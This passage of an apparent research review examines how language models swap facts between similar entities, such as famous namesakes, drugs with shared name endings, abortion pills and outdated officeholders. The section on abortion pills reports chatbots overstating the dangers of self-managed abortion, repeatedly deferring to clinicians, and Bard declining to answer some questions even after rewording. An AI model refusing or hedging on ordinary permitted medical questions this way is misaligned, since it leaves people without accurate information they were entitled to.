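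Their claim about confidence also needs qualifying. When the open models named the wrong director, they tended to be more confident if that director was popular (correlations of 0.19 to 0.31), but ChatGPT was slightly less confident (−0.11). Co-occurrence, the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the film and the director named, predicted ChatGPT's confidence much better. The correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, though only 0.04 for basketball. Ni and colleagues give the example of a model that names a film's producer when asked for its director. The producer may be no more famous than the director, but often appears alongside the film. They point out that these correlations don't show that popularity causes the confidence.

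### Fame tested against a base rate

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, supply the baseline that Ni and colleagues lack, and they used much newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2). They paired scientists with very similar careers and wrote a description that fitted both, followed by one fact that ruled one of them out. In one question, the candidates were Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the deciding fact was that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The models had to choose between the two names without searching the web. Error rates over 2,925 questions ranged from 2.5% for Gemini to 37.2% for DeepSeek without reasoning.

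The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions but in only 45% to 57% of the errors, depending on the model. We would expect the opposite if fame attracted errors. GPT-5.2, on its higher reasoning setting, chose wrongly 8.2% of the time when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.5% of the time otherwise.

A likely explanation is that models know more about famous people, including the facts that rule them out. Nearly everyone who writes about Einstein, for example, mentions his Nobel Prize. Hu and colleagues also asked about each scientist separately. Errors on the original questions were more common when a model didn't know the fact that ruled out the wrong scientist than when it didn't know the matching fact about the right one. But missing knowledge explained only some of the errors. With little reasoning, 61% of Claude's errors were on questions where it had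 answered both separate questions correctly. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is an association between a person and a particular attribute, such as an award or an institution, not a general preference for famous names. This is an inference, because the training data is secret and they couldn't count those associations.

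A different experiment did find a pull toward popular answers. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, kept each multiple-choice question the same and changed only the wrong options. In the "trap" version, all three wrong options were more popular than the right answer, and in the "reverse" version all three were less popular. Their headline result is a strong correlation between choosing a popular option and being wrong, but in the trap version this is true by design, since every wrong option is a popular one. Accuracy in the two versions is a fairer comparison:

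| | Wrong options more popular | Wrong options less popular |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.4% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.0% | 41.8% |

The two commercial models scored about nine points lower when the wrong options were popular, while the small open models' scores barely changed. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a globally famous option with little connection to the question can be easy to rule out, which may have offset the pull toward popular answers in some models.

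The two studies are compatible. Abdallah and colleagues held the question constant, which isolated the effect of an option's popularity. Hu and colleagues compared different questions, and models' greater knowledge of well-known entities more than offset any such effect. Unlike the questions in both studies, an ordinary user's question doesn't list options, so the model has to come up with any substitute itself.

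### When two entities share a name

Models favor the better-known entity more clearly when two entities share a name. Sedova and colleagues tested 49 ambiguous names, including Amazon and Nike. Amazon the company had over 38 million Wikipedia page views, and Nike the company had 18 million. None of the six models treated either name as a mythological figure when asked for its gender without a further hint. One replied that Amazon is a company and so has no gender.

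The difference in popularity didn't have to be large. Boeing the company had only about 1.5 times as many page views as its founder, but no model gave the founder's details when asked for the date of birth of "Boeing". When the person had more views than the company, as with Disney and Versace, the models tended to choose the person. Page views probably understate the imbalance for Boeing, because writers usually call the founder William Boeing and "Boeing" alone usually means the company.

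Recent models ignore a famous namesake when the context makes clear that the celebrity is not the person described. *When the Text Is Silent* gave ordinary people the names of 995 celebrities and described them with facts that contradicted the celebrity's life, such as being a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna never gave the celebrity's details instead. GPT-5.6 Luna did fill in the celebrity's details when the text omitted them, and offering it a bonus for specific answers made it do so 12.4 percentage points more often. A celebrity's name also raised an applicant's leadership rating when the profile listed only hobbies, by 0.28 points out of ten in Gemini 3.8 Flash and by 0.22 in GPT-5.6 Luna.

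### Does fame protect the entity in the question?

The fame of the entity asked about matters as well as that of the substitute, since many contested drugs and politicians are very well known. Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty (2024), in *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models*, argue that extreme popularity causes problems of its own. They put questions to several sizes of Llama 2, wording each question ten different ways. The more popular the entities in a question were, the more the quality of the answers varied between wordings, and the less attention the models paid to the words that named the subject and the relation (for example, "director").

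The greater variation may not mean much. A model that gets an obscure question wrong in all ten wordings counts as more consistent than one that gets a popular question right in seven of them, so variation would rise with popularity simply because the model knew some of the answers. Bajpai and colleagues also report that, inside the largest Llama 2, different relations such as director and screenwriter looked more alike for popular subjects. That could plausibly cause property transfers, but the statistical evidence is weak (p = 0.097, above the usual threshold of 0.05).

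Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, have better evidence that fame changes the kind of error. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the output changed, to separate wrong answers that depended strongly on the name from those that didn't. One example of a name-dependent error is that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city often mentioned with him in the training data. For Llama 3 8B, such errors made up 1% of all answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of answers about the most popular, while other errors fell from 94% to 34%. The model was right far more often about popular subjects, but about three in ten of its errors on them came from an association with the name, compared with one in a hundred for obscure subjects. These errors were also much harder to detect from the model's internal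 states, because they looked like correct recall.

This doesn't measure substitution, because a fact associated with Obama isn't necessarily a fact about someone else. But politicians, laws and drugs on opposite sides of a dispute often appear together, and the same process could lead a model to give a rival's vote or a rival drug's mechanism.

Among newer models, the effect of fame varies. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compares how accurately and completely three models describe entities at three levels of popularity. GPT-5.4 gave 24% of the recorded facts about the least popular entities and 39% about the most popular, but the share of its statements that were correct barely changed (76% to 79%). So GPT-5.4 mostly left out facts about obscure entities rather than making many more false claims about them. DeepSeek V3.2 became both more complete and more accurate as popularity increased, with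 its share of correct statements rising from 51% to 63%. Llama 4 Scout changed little on either measure.

Popularity can even be a disadvantage when developers update a model. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) finds that training a model on new facts is more likely to cause errors on facts it previously got right if those facts involve heavily referenced entities. If an approved use or a voting rule changes often, updating the model each time could cause such errors in related facts.

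### What frequency can explain

The training experiments establish that frequency can cause substitutions in small models, and the results on shared names and popular options suggest that some of the effect remains in larger ones. The evidence does not establish that most wrong answers drift toward better-known entities, and the best test on models from the past year found the reverse for pairs of scientists. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to repeat Zhang and colleagues' pretraining experiment at the scale of a 2026 model, and outsiders can't calculate P for a commercial model without its training data.

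For a pair like levonorgestrel and mifepristone, page views or mentions are therefore a poor guide to which drug's facts will end up in answers about the other. A better guide would be how often the question's wording appears with each answer. Questions about "the pill that ends a pregnancy" and "the pill you take after sex" involve different counts, and the drug that appears more often with the wording could differ between them. Researchers would have to match these counts, as well as overall fame, before attributing any remaining difference to political salience.

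## Do models confuse one drug with another?

Related drugs often have similar names by design. The World Health Organization assigns standard word parts to classes of drugs, so a pharmacist who sees an unfamiliar name ending in "-cillin" can tell it is a type of penicillin. A language model can use the same clue, but if it has learned a lot about the ending and very little about the particular drug, it may describe a better-known relative instead. Researchers have found clear examples of this with real drugs, but there is much less evidence on politically contested ones.

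### Fictitious drugs with real endings

The most thorough study is *What's in a Name?* by Kaijie Mo and colleagues. They took 653 standard word parts from an American Medical Association list and used three names for each. For "-cillin", the names were ampicillin (a real antibiotic), "dimicillin" (an invented beginning with the real ending) and "dimiglimto" (invented throughout). They searched Google to check that the invented drugs didn't exist.

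They gave these names to ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and several small models built for medicine. In one test, the question was "What is dimicillin?" and the choices were the definition implied by the name's ending, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In the other, they asked whether the drug was effective and appropriate for treating a particular condition, and a separate model judged whether the reply treated the drug as real.

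In both tests, the models accepted fictitious drug names with real endings more readily than entirely invented names. In the multiple-choice test, the effect was stronger in larger models, presumably because they had learned the endings better. The medical models did worst on the open-ended questions, and one of them, Meditron3-7B, treated almost any string of letters as a drug. Even "tablecillin" could be accepted as a drug. Telling the models to reason first made them less likely to accept fictitious drugs, but also slightly more likely to reject real ones.

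Guessing a drug's class from its ending is reasonable, since a real drug called dimicillin would probably be an antibiotic, but models usually don't present it as a guess. When Gemini 3 Flash accepted a fictitious drug, it expressed uncertainty only 1.8% of the time, compared with 27% for OLMo 3 7B and 34% for Meditron3-7B.

### Measuring reliance on the ending

To find out whether models also rely on endings for real drugs, Mo and colleagues varied the two halves of each name separately. Here is an example with invented numbers, which stand for the probability that a model picks the penicillin definition:

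| | Real ending | Invented ending |
|---|---|---|
| Real beginning | ampicillin: 0.9 | ampiglimto: 0.2 |
| Invented beginning | dimicillin: 0.7 | dimiglimto: 0.1 |

The real name raises the probability by 0.8 over the wholly invented one. The *affix score* is the share of this rise that the ending produces by itself (an affix is a word part such as "-cillin"):

affix score = (p<sub>dimicillin</sub> − p<sub>dimiglimto</sub>) ÷ (p<sub>ampicillin</sub> − p<sub>dimiglimto</sub>) = 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75

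A *stem score* does the same for the beginning of the name, here 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 0.125. The remaining 0.125 is the *holistic score*, the share of the rise that appears only when the right beginning and ending occur together. The three scores always add up to 1. For each real drug, the researchers averaged them over ten sets of invented names.

They calculated the scores for three models with about 7 billion parameters. In the multiple-choice test, the 653 real drugs divided as follows (the few that depended on the beginning or had no dominant score are left out):

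| | Mainly the ending | Mainly the whole name | No reliable signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 120 | 115 | 384 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 206 | 157 | 250 |
| Meditron3-7B | 204 | 152 | 242 |

"No reliable signal" means the model hardly distinguished the real drug from nonsense. Many drugs on the list are obscure, and 37 of them never appear in OLMo's training text.

Relying on the ending of a drug's name did little harm in this test, because the ending usually indicates the right class. OLMo chose the correct definition for 74% of the drugs it knew mainly by their endings and 76% of those it knew by their whole names. The gap was wider on the open-ended questions, where OLMo treated 59% of the first group and 70% of the second as real medicines. The ending also doesn't indicate facts that differ within a class, such as a dose or a trial result.

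A model's explanation rarely shows that its answer depended on the ending of a drug's name. When Mo and colleagues asked the three models to justify their answers about 70 drugs where this had happened, each model chose the right definition for 51 to 65 of them, but none mentioned the ending more than three times.

### When a real drug gets another drug's facts

Mo and colleagues asked OLMo 3 7B whether antazoline works for allergic conjunctivitis, an inflammation of the eyes. Antazoline is an antihistamine, and treating this condition is one of its main uses. The model replied that antazoline constricts blood vessels and reduces redness without treating the allergy, and it recommended antihistamines instead. This is a property transfer, because the model gave antazoline the properties of naphazoline, a decongestant whose name has the same ending.

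Antazoline's affix score was 2.27. A score above 1 means the model accepted invented names ending in "-azoline" more readily than it accepted antazoline. The ending may not be the only cause, because some eye drops contain both antazoline and naphazoline, so the two names also appear together in text. Naphazoline is the most likely substitute, but not the only candidate, because other drugs ending in "-azoline" also constrict blood vessels.

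Asked about seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, and lung cancer, OLMo gave facts that belong to several other drugs. It described a breast cancer drug that blocks the proteins CDK4 and CDK6, which is true of better-known drugs ending in "-ciclib". It also said seliciclib had succeeded in trials, including "MONALISA", which looks like a misspelling of MONALEESA, the name of a series of ribociclib trials. Similar names don't explain every borrowed fact, since OLMo also gave seliciclib the code name ABT-199, which belongs to the leukaemia drug venetoclax.

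Mo and colleagues found no facts from related drugs in OLMo's answers about minocycline and zolpidem, which the model recognised mainly by their whole names. The zolpidem answer mentioned a product called "Zolpimistine", which seems to be invented. These four drugs are illustrations, so they can't show how often a model transfers facts from one drug to another.

The study's only figure for how often models apply facts about real drugs to a fictitious one comes from 70 answers in which various models had treated a fictitious drug as real. Two annotators, one with a medical background, checked each claim against information about real drugs. They traced every claim to a real drug in 22 answers, some claims in 33, and none in 15, so 55 of the 70 answers (about 79%) contained facts about real drugs. Often the model had mistaken the fictitious name for another name for a real drug.

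The 79% figure is not a substitution rate. The sample left out every answer in which a model rejected the name. The drugs in it also don't exist, so a model had no correct facts to give, whereas it would at least sometimes know the correct facts about a real drug. Finally, "traceable to real drugs" is a looser standard than the two-part test, since "treats bacterial infections" is true of dozens of drugs.

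### Rare drugs and what happens inside the model

If models rely on the ending of a drug's name when they know little about the drug, they should do so mostly for drugs that are rare in their training text. Mo and colleagues could test this on OLMo because its training text is public. In the multiple-choice test, drugs that appeared more often in that text had lower affix scores (a correlation of −0.21) and higher holistic scores (0.17). On the open-ended questions, the affix score had no reliable relationship with frequency. The multiple-choice effect is in the expected direction but weak, so a drug's frequency is a poor guide to whether a model will rely on the ending of its name.

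Versions of OLMo saved at different stages of its training suggest why the fallback exists. The model learned what the endings mean before it learned to recognise particular drugs, and it may never learn to recognise a drug that it rarely encounters.

The researchers then used *activation patching* to find where the model carries information about the ending. They ran OLMo on a wholly invented name and replaced one of its internal vectors with the matching vector from a run on a name with a real ending. If this made the definition implied by the ending more likely, the vector must have carried information about the ending. Across 168 cases, the effect was strongest at the last token of the drug's name, in roughly layers 2 to 10 of 32. In later layers, it was strongest at the end of the prompt. Using a name with a real beginning instead of a real ending had much less effect.

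For drugs that the model recognised by the ending of their names, a vector from an invented name with the right ending worked almost as well as one from the real name, so the model had little information in those early layers to distinguish the drug from others in its class. For drugs that it recognised by their whole names, the vector from the real name had a clearly larger effect than the one from an invented name.

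Mo and colleagues could also increase or decrease the reliance on endings by shifting the vectors along a single direction, much as other researchers did with familiarity in Gemma 2. A strong shift at layer 8 moved the answer toward "non-existent drug" for 84% of the fictitious drugs that had been confidently accepted. The opposite shift moved the answer toward the definition that the ending implies for 76% of those that had been confidently rejected.

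### Ingredients guessed from a medicine's name

The standard endings of drug names are informative, but the names of traditional Chinese medicines can be misleading. New Snow Tablets, for example, contain no snow. Models rely on these names as well. In *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, all small or now old, to list the ingredients of 220 medicines from China's official pharmacopoeia. All eight got most of the lists wrong.

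Some answers only repeated the drug's name. Saiga Horn Capsules have ten ingredients, but one model listed only saiga horn. Other answers filled the list with common herbs. Xinnaojian Tablets contain only tea leaves, but HuatuoGPT2-7B, a medical model, listed ten other ingredients. It also answered no when asked directly whether the ingredient was tea.

Li and colleagues give examples of guessing from names but no rate. They did measure how often models overused common herbs. Licorice is in 55 of the 220 medicines (25%), but one model put it in 153 of its answers (70%). This shows a strong bias toward a frequent answer, but adding one common herb doesn't show that the model confused the medicine with another particular one. An ingredient list that belonged to a different medicine would be clear evidence of that, and Li and colleagues didn't check for it.

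The models also checked ingredient lists, half of which were wrong. One general model accepted every list and so scored 50%. When it was given the relevant pages of the pharmacopoeia, it reached 82%, though its scores imply that it still accepted 39 of the 110 false lists.

### Two names for one drug

Models can also make mistakes when a drug is called by a different name. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a test called RABBITS by replacing generic names with brand names in 726 medical exam questions ("Tylenol" for "acetaminophen", say). Physicians checked that the questions still made sense.

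Across 23 models, all since superseded, accuracy fell by about four percentage points on average. GPT-4o dropped from 90.4% to 87.4% and Llama 3 70B from 76.6% to 69.7%. The largest fall was 8.6 points. Two models improved, including Gemini 1 Pro, which gained 4.1 points. When asked directly, the larger models could match brand names to generic names more than 97% of the time.

Part of the reason may be that brand names are rarer. In Dolma, a public collection of training text, the median generic name in the study appeared about 137,000 times and the median brand name about 700 times. Gallifant and colleagues also suspect that models memorised exam questions. Their overlap check flagged 99% of one exam's test questions as appearing in Dolma but only 34% of the other's, and accuracy fell more on the second exam. A model may have memorised the first exam so well that changing a drug's name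 made little difference.

RABBITS measures whether models still answer correctly when a drug is called by a different name, such as Tylenol instead of acetaminophen. Both names refer to the same drug, so the test doesn't show whether models confuse one drug with another. A model that fails the Tylenol version hasn't connected that name with its information about the drug, and its wrong answer may not be true of any other drug.

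*Reliability of large language model knowledge* (2024), a follow-up on cancer drugs by the same group, found that the choice of name could also affect how a model described a drug. GPT-3.5 was more likely to call a drug effective and free of side effects under its brand name (odds ratios of 1.43 and 1.76, respectively). But its longer descriptions were more positive about the generic names. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o treated brand and generic names more evenly. All three models scored below 26% on four-option questions about drug interactions, about what guessing would give, so the lack of a difference between brand and generic names on those questions means little.

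Gallifant and colleagues left brand names such as "Today" and "Perform" out of RABBITS because they are also everyday words. "Plan B" poses the same problem, since most people who use the phrase don't mean the contraceptive.

### Abortion pills: a swap or too much caution?

The most detailed study of a contested drug is *Automating untruths*, an early paper in which Hayley McMahon and Bryan McMahon put 65 questions about abortion pills to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT correctly described how to take mifepristone with misoprostol and how to take misoprostol alone, and it called the pills safe and effective under a clinician's supervision. But it repeatedly described self-managed abortion, in which someone takes the same pills without a clinician, as dangerous and more likely to cause complications. According to the research they cite, self-managed abortion with both drugs is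 about 96% effective, fewer than 1% of people have a serious adverse event, and the risk of complications is not significantly higher than with a clinician.

The study doesn't show that ChatGPT confused abortion pills with a more dangerous method. The model might have transferred warnings that are true of poison or physical injury, which are also ways of ending a pregnancy without a clinician. But it defined self-managed medication abortion correctly, and "dangerous" describes too many things to identify what it might have confused the pills with. McMahon and McMahon also sorted the answers by theme without counting errors, so there is no error rate to compare with other drugs.

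Excessive caution is a simpler explanation. Developers train chatbots to refer medical questions to professionals, and ChatGPT repeatedly said that it couldn't give medical advice and that a clinician should be involved. It might well have given similar warnings about taking any prescription drug unsupervised, but the study didn't test this. Or the model may have repeated claims from its training text. *Online Misleading Information About Women's Reproductive Health*, a review of earlier studies, found that misleading statements about contraception and abortion were mostly about invented or exaggerated risks.

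Chatbots of that period sometimes refused to answer out of caution. Mediboina, Badam and Chodavarapu (2024), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Information on Medication Abortion*, put 14 questions to ChatGPT and Google's Bard in October 2023. Bard at first declined to answer five, and it never answered two, even after rewording. Refusals later became rare, at least on other health topics. epocrates' *Confident answers, shaky facts* (2026) describes a February 2025 test in which five chatbots refused only two of 250 prompts.

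Mediboina and colleagues also published a table of the errors they found. None of the errors is a fact about emergency contraception, but one looks like a confusion between the two abortion drugs. Both chatbots described swallowing misoprostol, which patients should dissolve in the mouth or use vaginally. Mifepristone is the drug that patients swallow. ChatGPT made the same mistake in McMahon and McMahon's study. However, Mediboina and colleagues explain that experts no longer recommend swallowing misoprostol because it works less well that way. The chatbots may therefore have given outdated advice about the right drug, and we can't tell from the answers alone which mistake they made.

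### Tests of newer models

Newer tests give very different error rates, largely because of how the researchers chose the questions. In January 2026, Psilopatis and colleagues tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot, on their ten contraception cases. All three covered every essential point in every case. In the emergency contraception case, a patient had vomited an hour after taking ulipristal, and all three correctly advised another dose. But with only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 72% to 100%, so the true error rate could still be substantial. The researchers also asked all ten questions in one chat, which would have helped the models recognise that the subject was contraception.

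By contrast, 13 models failed about 60% of the time on *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025). Models had already got its 96 questions wrong, so the figure is not an error rate for ordinary questions. One of its eight categories covers wrong doses and other medication errors, but it doesn't distinguish another drug's dose from any other wrong dose.

*Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, a study of uncontested drugs, also doesn't measure how often chatbots confuse one drug with another. The researchers checked what Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini said about 20 cancer drugs against a fact sheet for each drug. Copilot's answers were 92.7% accurate on average, and Gemini's were 97.6%. Comparing the false statements with the fact sheets for the other 19 drugs would have shown how many were true of a different drug.

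In Salon's *AI's abortion misinformation problem* (2026), representatives of abortion-rights groups complain that current chatbots leave out options such as pills by post and refer people to anti-abortion centres. They don't mention chatbots confusing one drug with another.

### Contested pairs

As of December 2026, a search finds no documented case of a chatbot confusing mifepristone with emergency contraception. This is only weak evidence that such confusion is rare, because few studies would have recorded it. The search did not cover confusion between ivermectin and hydroxychloroquine, both promoted as COVID-19 treatments, or between puberty blockers and cross-sex hormones.

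The findings on endings suggest that a model relying on parts of names would confuse mifepristone with ulipristal, the emergency contraceptive sold as ella, more easily than with levonorgestrel. Mifepristone and ulipristal share the letters "pris" in their names, and both drugs act on the body's progesterone receptors. The question from Psilopatis and colleagues was not a hard test of this confusion, because it stated that ulipristal was emergency contraception.

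People may also confuse the emergency contraceptives Plan B and ella. For *The Difference between Plan b and ella®?*, Kaur, Fontanilla and colleagues (2020) had researchers phone pharmacies in Hawaii, posing as patients or providers. The quotation in the paper's title describes the two drugs as "basically the same thing".

The other contested pairs don't share endings either. Ivermectin sounds like doramectin, a veterinary drug, and hydroxychloroquine sounds like chloroquine. The puberty blockers leuprorelin and triptorelin end in "-relin", unlike the hormones testosterone and estradiol. If models do confuse the drugs in these pairs, similar names are unlikely to be the reason. A more plausible reason is that articles about the controversy mention both drugs, or that people ask about both in the same words.

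## Do models mix up politicians, candidates and officeholders?

Offices change hands, politicians share names with other people, and thousands of candidates run for similar offices on the same day. A model may therefore name the previous holder of an office, attribute facts about a namesake to a candidate, or put a real politician in the wrong race. Journalists and researchers have documented all three errors, so the evidence of swaps is much stronger for politicians than for contested drugs.

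### The previous officeholder

In late May 2025, about three weeks after Leo XIV became pope, public broadcasters in Finland and the Netherlands asked chatbots who the pope was. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave an answer naming Francis. Copilot's answer also included the date of Francis's death.

The question was part of *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and rated about 3,000 answers. The main figures cover 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30 questions. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of these answers and a significant accuracy problem in 20%.

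The study's examples include four posts for which a chatbot named someone who had already left:

| Post | Chatbot | Name given | Actual holder | In office since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini | Francis | Leo XIV | May 2025 |
| German chancellor | ChatGPT | Olaf Scholz | Friedrich Merz | May 2025 |
| NATO secretary general | ChatGPT | Jens Stoltenberg | Mark Rutte | October 2024 |
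| Belgian justice minister | Gemini | Paul Van Tigchelt | Annelies Verlinden | February 2025 |

In each of these cases, the model gives an answer from the wrong time, such as the previous governor's name. Copilot made a similar mistake with an event. When asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, it gave the 2024 results instead of those from the previous month.

The 20% figure includes errors about the right subject, such as wrong death tolls and altered quotations, so it doesn't measure how often models answer about the wrong one. In May 2025, for instance, Gemini and ChatGPT described Donald Trump's second term as only a possibility, which was outdated but still about the right person.

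In one error, ChatGPT replaced a less famous politician with a more famous one. It credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair", but the article it cited correctly attributed the words to Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister. This is only one case, and Zelensky's name probably appears in most articles about the deal, so fame may not explain the error.

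The study tested chatbots that are now old, with ChatGPT running on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. They were already improving, though slowly. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% in December 2024 to 25% in mid-2025.

An earlier audit gives better evidence of whether such swaps recur, because the researchers repeated their questions. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023) tested Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot (now called Copilot) that combined GPT-4 with web search, on the October 2023 elections in Switzerland and the German states of Bavaria and Hesse. When the researchers asked 13 times who the parties' lead candidates in Hesse were, Bing Chat got the full list right three times. It frequently named Volker Bouffier for the centre-right CDU, although he had retired from politics more than a year earlier.

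The answers varied from day to day. On 21 August, in reply to a similar question, Bing Chat named two outdated candidates, Bouffier for the CDU and René Rock for the liberal FDP. Three days later it correctly named Boris Rhein and Stefan Naas, but a week after that it gave outdated candidates again. The correct names were online the whole time. Answers to the researchers' daily questions hardly improved as the elections approached.

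Bing Chat also made up scandals about politicians, but it never gave the same story twice when the researchers repeated a question. Bouffier's name, however, appeared repeatedly, which suggests a systematic swap.

In another example from Switzerland, the researchers asked Bing Chat 27 times in German who would be elected to the Federal Council, the country's government, in 2023. It answered correctly 11 times, evaded the question three times and made an error 13 times. One of the wrong answers named Albert Rösti and Elisabeth Baume-Schneider, who had won their seats in the previous year's election, in December 2022.

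### Why the old name comes back

A model may name a predecessor because its training text ended before the successor took over. Or the text may cover both people, with the older name displacing the newer one. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* offers a way to separate these cases. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares each answer with a timeline of everyone who has held the post and with a reference date for the model, presumably the end of its training text. Suppose (the example is invented) that A held an office until 2021, B held it from 2021 to 2025, and C has held it since:

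| Name in the answer | Training text ends in 2023 | Training text ends in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Already outdated when the text ended | Already outdated when the text ended |
| B | Correct when the text ended | Already outdated when the text ended |
| C | Correct, probably thanks to a web search | Correct |

If the training text ends in 2023, B is the latest officeholder in it. If it ends in 2026, the model has had a chance to learn about C, so a lack of data is less likely to explain why it answers B.

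Most of the well-known examples probably belong in the 2023 column. GPT-4's training text mostly ended in September 2021, and Bouffier was premier of Hesse until May 2022. GPT-4o was first released in May 2024, before Rutte, Merz or Leo took office, although OpenAI updated it later. These chatbots could search the web, so either the search results must also have failed to correct the old name, or the model must not have used them.

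The other cause is displacement, where a model has the newer fact but still favours the older one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studies this in four open models. It looks only at cases where a model preferred the old officeholder when asked in the standard way but could produce the new one when the prompt mentioned time. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, displacement was most common for handovers in 2020 and 2021. Llama 3.1 8B, whose training text is more recent, also showed it often for handovers between 2022 and 2024.

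Knowledge overshadowing would lead us to expect roughly this. When someone has just taken office, the training text contains years of articles about the predecessor and only weeks or months of articles about the successor. Scholz was chancellor for 41 months. If a model's training text ended three months after Merz took over, and articles about the chancellor appeared at a steady rate, the ratio would be about 14 to 1, well within the range that Zhang and colleagues tested. But real articles usually have dates that help the model tell the two periods apart, so the error rates from that study can't be applied directly.

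*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* also covers posts outside politics. Its five categories are heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. The problem was strongest for heads of state and chief executives. Since chief executives are affected too, a change of officeholder seems enough to cause the error, even without a political dispute. The comparison is rough, though, because those two categories were the smallest (183 and 208 cases), and the researchers don't appear to have matched the people in different categories for fame.

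### Facts borrowed from namesakes

In 2024, AlgorithmWatch tested chatbots and models before state elections in Thuringia, Saxony and Brandenburg. Its report *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* describes answers about candidates that combined information from several people with the same name.

In another invented example, a candidate for Saxony's parliament shares her name with a dentist in Leipzig and a professor in Hamburg. An answer about the candidate might give her party, the dentist's home town and the professor's publications. The name is right, so the last two claims are property transfers, each from a different substitute. Voters who know little about the candidate would have no reason to doubt them.

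AlgorithmWatch attributes these errors to models extrapolating too confidently from limited information. A common name can appear often in the training text even if the candidate hardly appears. The model then has many facts attached to the name but little to indicate which are about the candidate. In *When the Text Is Silent*, context was enough to rule out a famous namesake, but it may help less with two obscure people. Even if the question gives the candidate's party and state, the model may have too little information about either person to identify the right one.

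Models that lack information sometimes invent an answer instead of swapping in another person or party. They invented names for the party Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht, which was only founded in January 2024. This would count as a swap only if one of those names belonged to another party.

The audit was very large, with 817 questions and 598,717 answers, but its error rates don't separate merged namesakes from other mistakes:

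| Model | Inaccurate answers |
|---|---|
| Copilot, when it answered | 5–10% |
| GPT-4o | about 14% |
| GPT-3.5 | about 30% |
| Gemini | 45% before the first two elections, 60% before the third |

Only the Copilot figure comes from the chatbot that the public used. The researchers queried the other models through APIs. Google's public chatbot blocked election questions so effectively that its users would rarely have seen Gemini's errors.

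Copilot's safeguards blocked about 80% of questions about election processes, but only 2% of some kinds of questions about parties or candidates. Little-known candidates, whom the models already had trouble identifying, were therefore poorly protected against mistakes.

When a model confuses two people with the same name, readers can also easily mistake the error for an invention, because the scandal it attributes to a candidate may have involved an obscure namesake.

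### Real politicians in the wrong race

Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, The Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides and examined 3,000 of them. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises the findings. A guide for a Wyoming resident presented local politicians as candidates for federal office. A guide that ChatGPT wrote for a Missouri resident included a US Senate race, although neither of the state's seats was up for election.

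The Wyoming error is a swap, because the politicians were real but were running for something else. The Missouri error is harder to classify. It would be a swap if the guide listed people who had run in a different race, such as Missouri's 2024 Senate election, but an invention if the race had no real counterpart.

The Post also checked whether the chatbots could find the congressional district for an exact address. They failed to find one 48% of the time. When they did give a district, it was wrong 22% of the time, so about 11% of all attempts produced a wrong district. The "nearly 48-percent error rate" in the article's subheading is the share of attempts that produced no district.

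That 11% is the closest figure in any of these audits to a substitution rate. To list the candidates for someone's seat in the House of Representatives, a chatbot has to identify the district from the address and then the candidates from the district. As in Lindsey and colleagues' experiment with Texas and California, an error in the first step can make the result wrong even if the second step works perfectly, so a guide with the wrong district may accurately list the candidates for a neighboring one.

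Some of the wrong districts may come from old maps, since Texas, California and several other states redrew their boundaries before the election. The Wyoming error must have another cause, because the whole state is a single House district. According to Wilkins, the false information in the guides usually came from other AI-generated websites. If one of those sites had already listed a local politician in a federal race, the chatbot copied another program's mistake.

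Chatbots have done better when the question named the constituency, so they didn't have to identify it first. For the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*, researchers asked who was standing in Alyn and Deeside, in north-east Wales. GPT-4o and Perplexity both listed the right candidates with the right parties, but one constituency doesn't show how reliable they were in general. States United's *AI and Elections*, a more recent test of ChatGPT and Google's AI before the 2026 midterms, included questions about candidates and found that accuracy was improving but answers were still incomplete and inconsistent.

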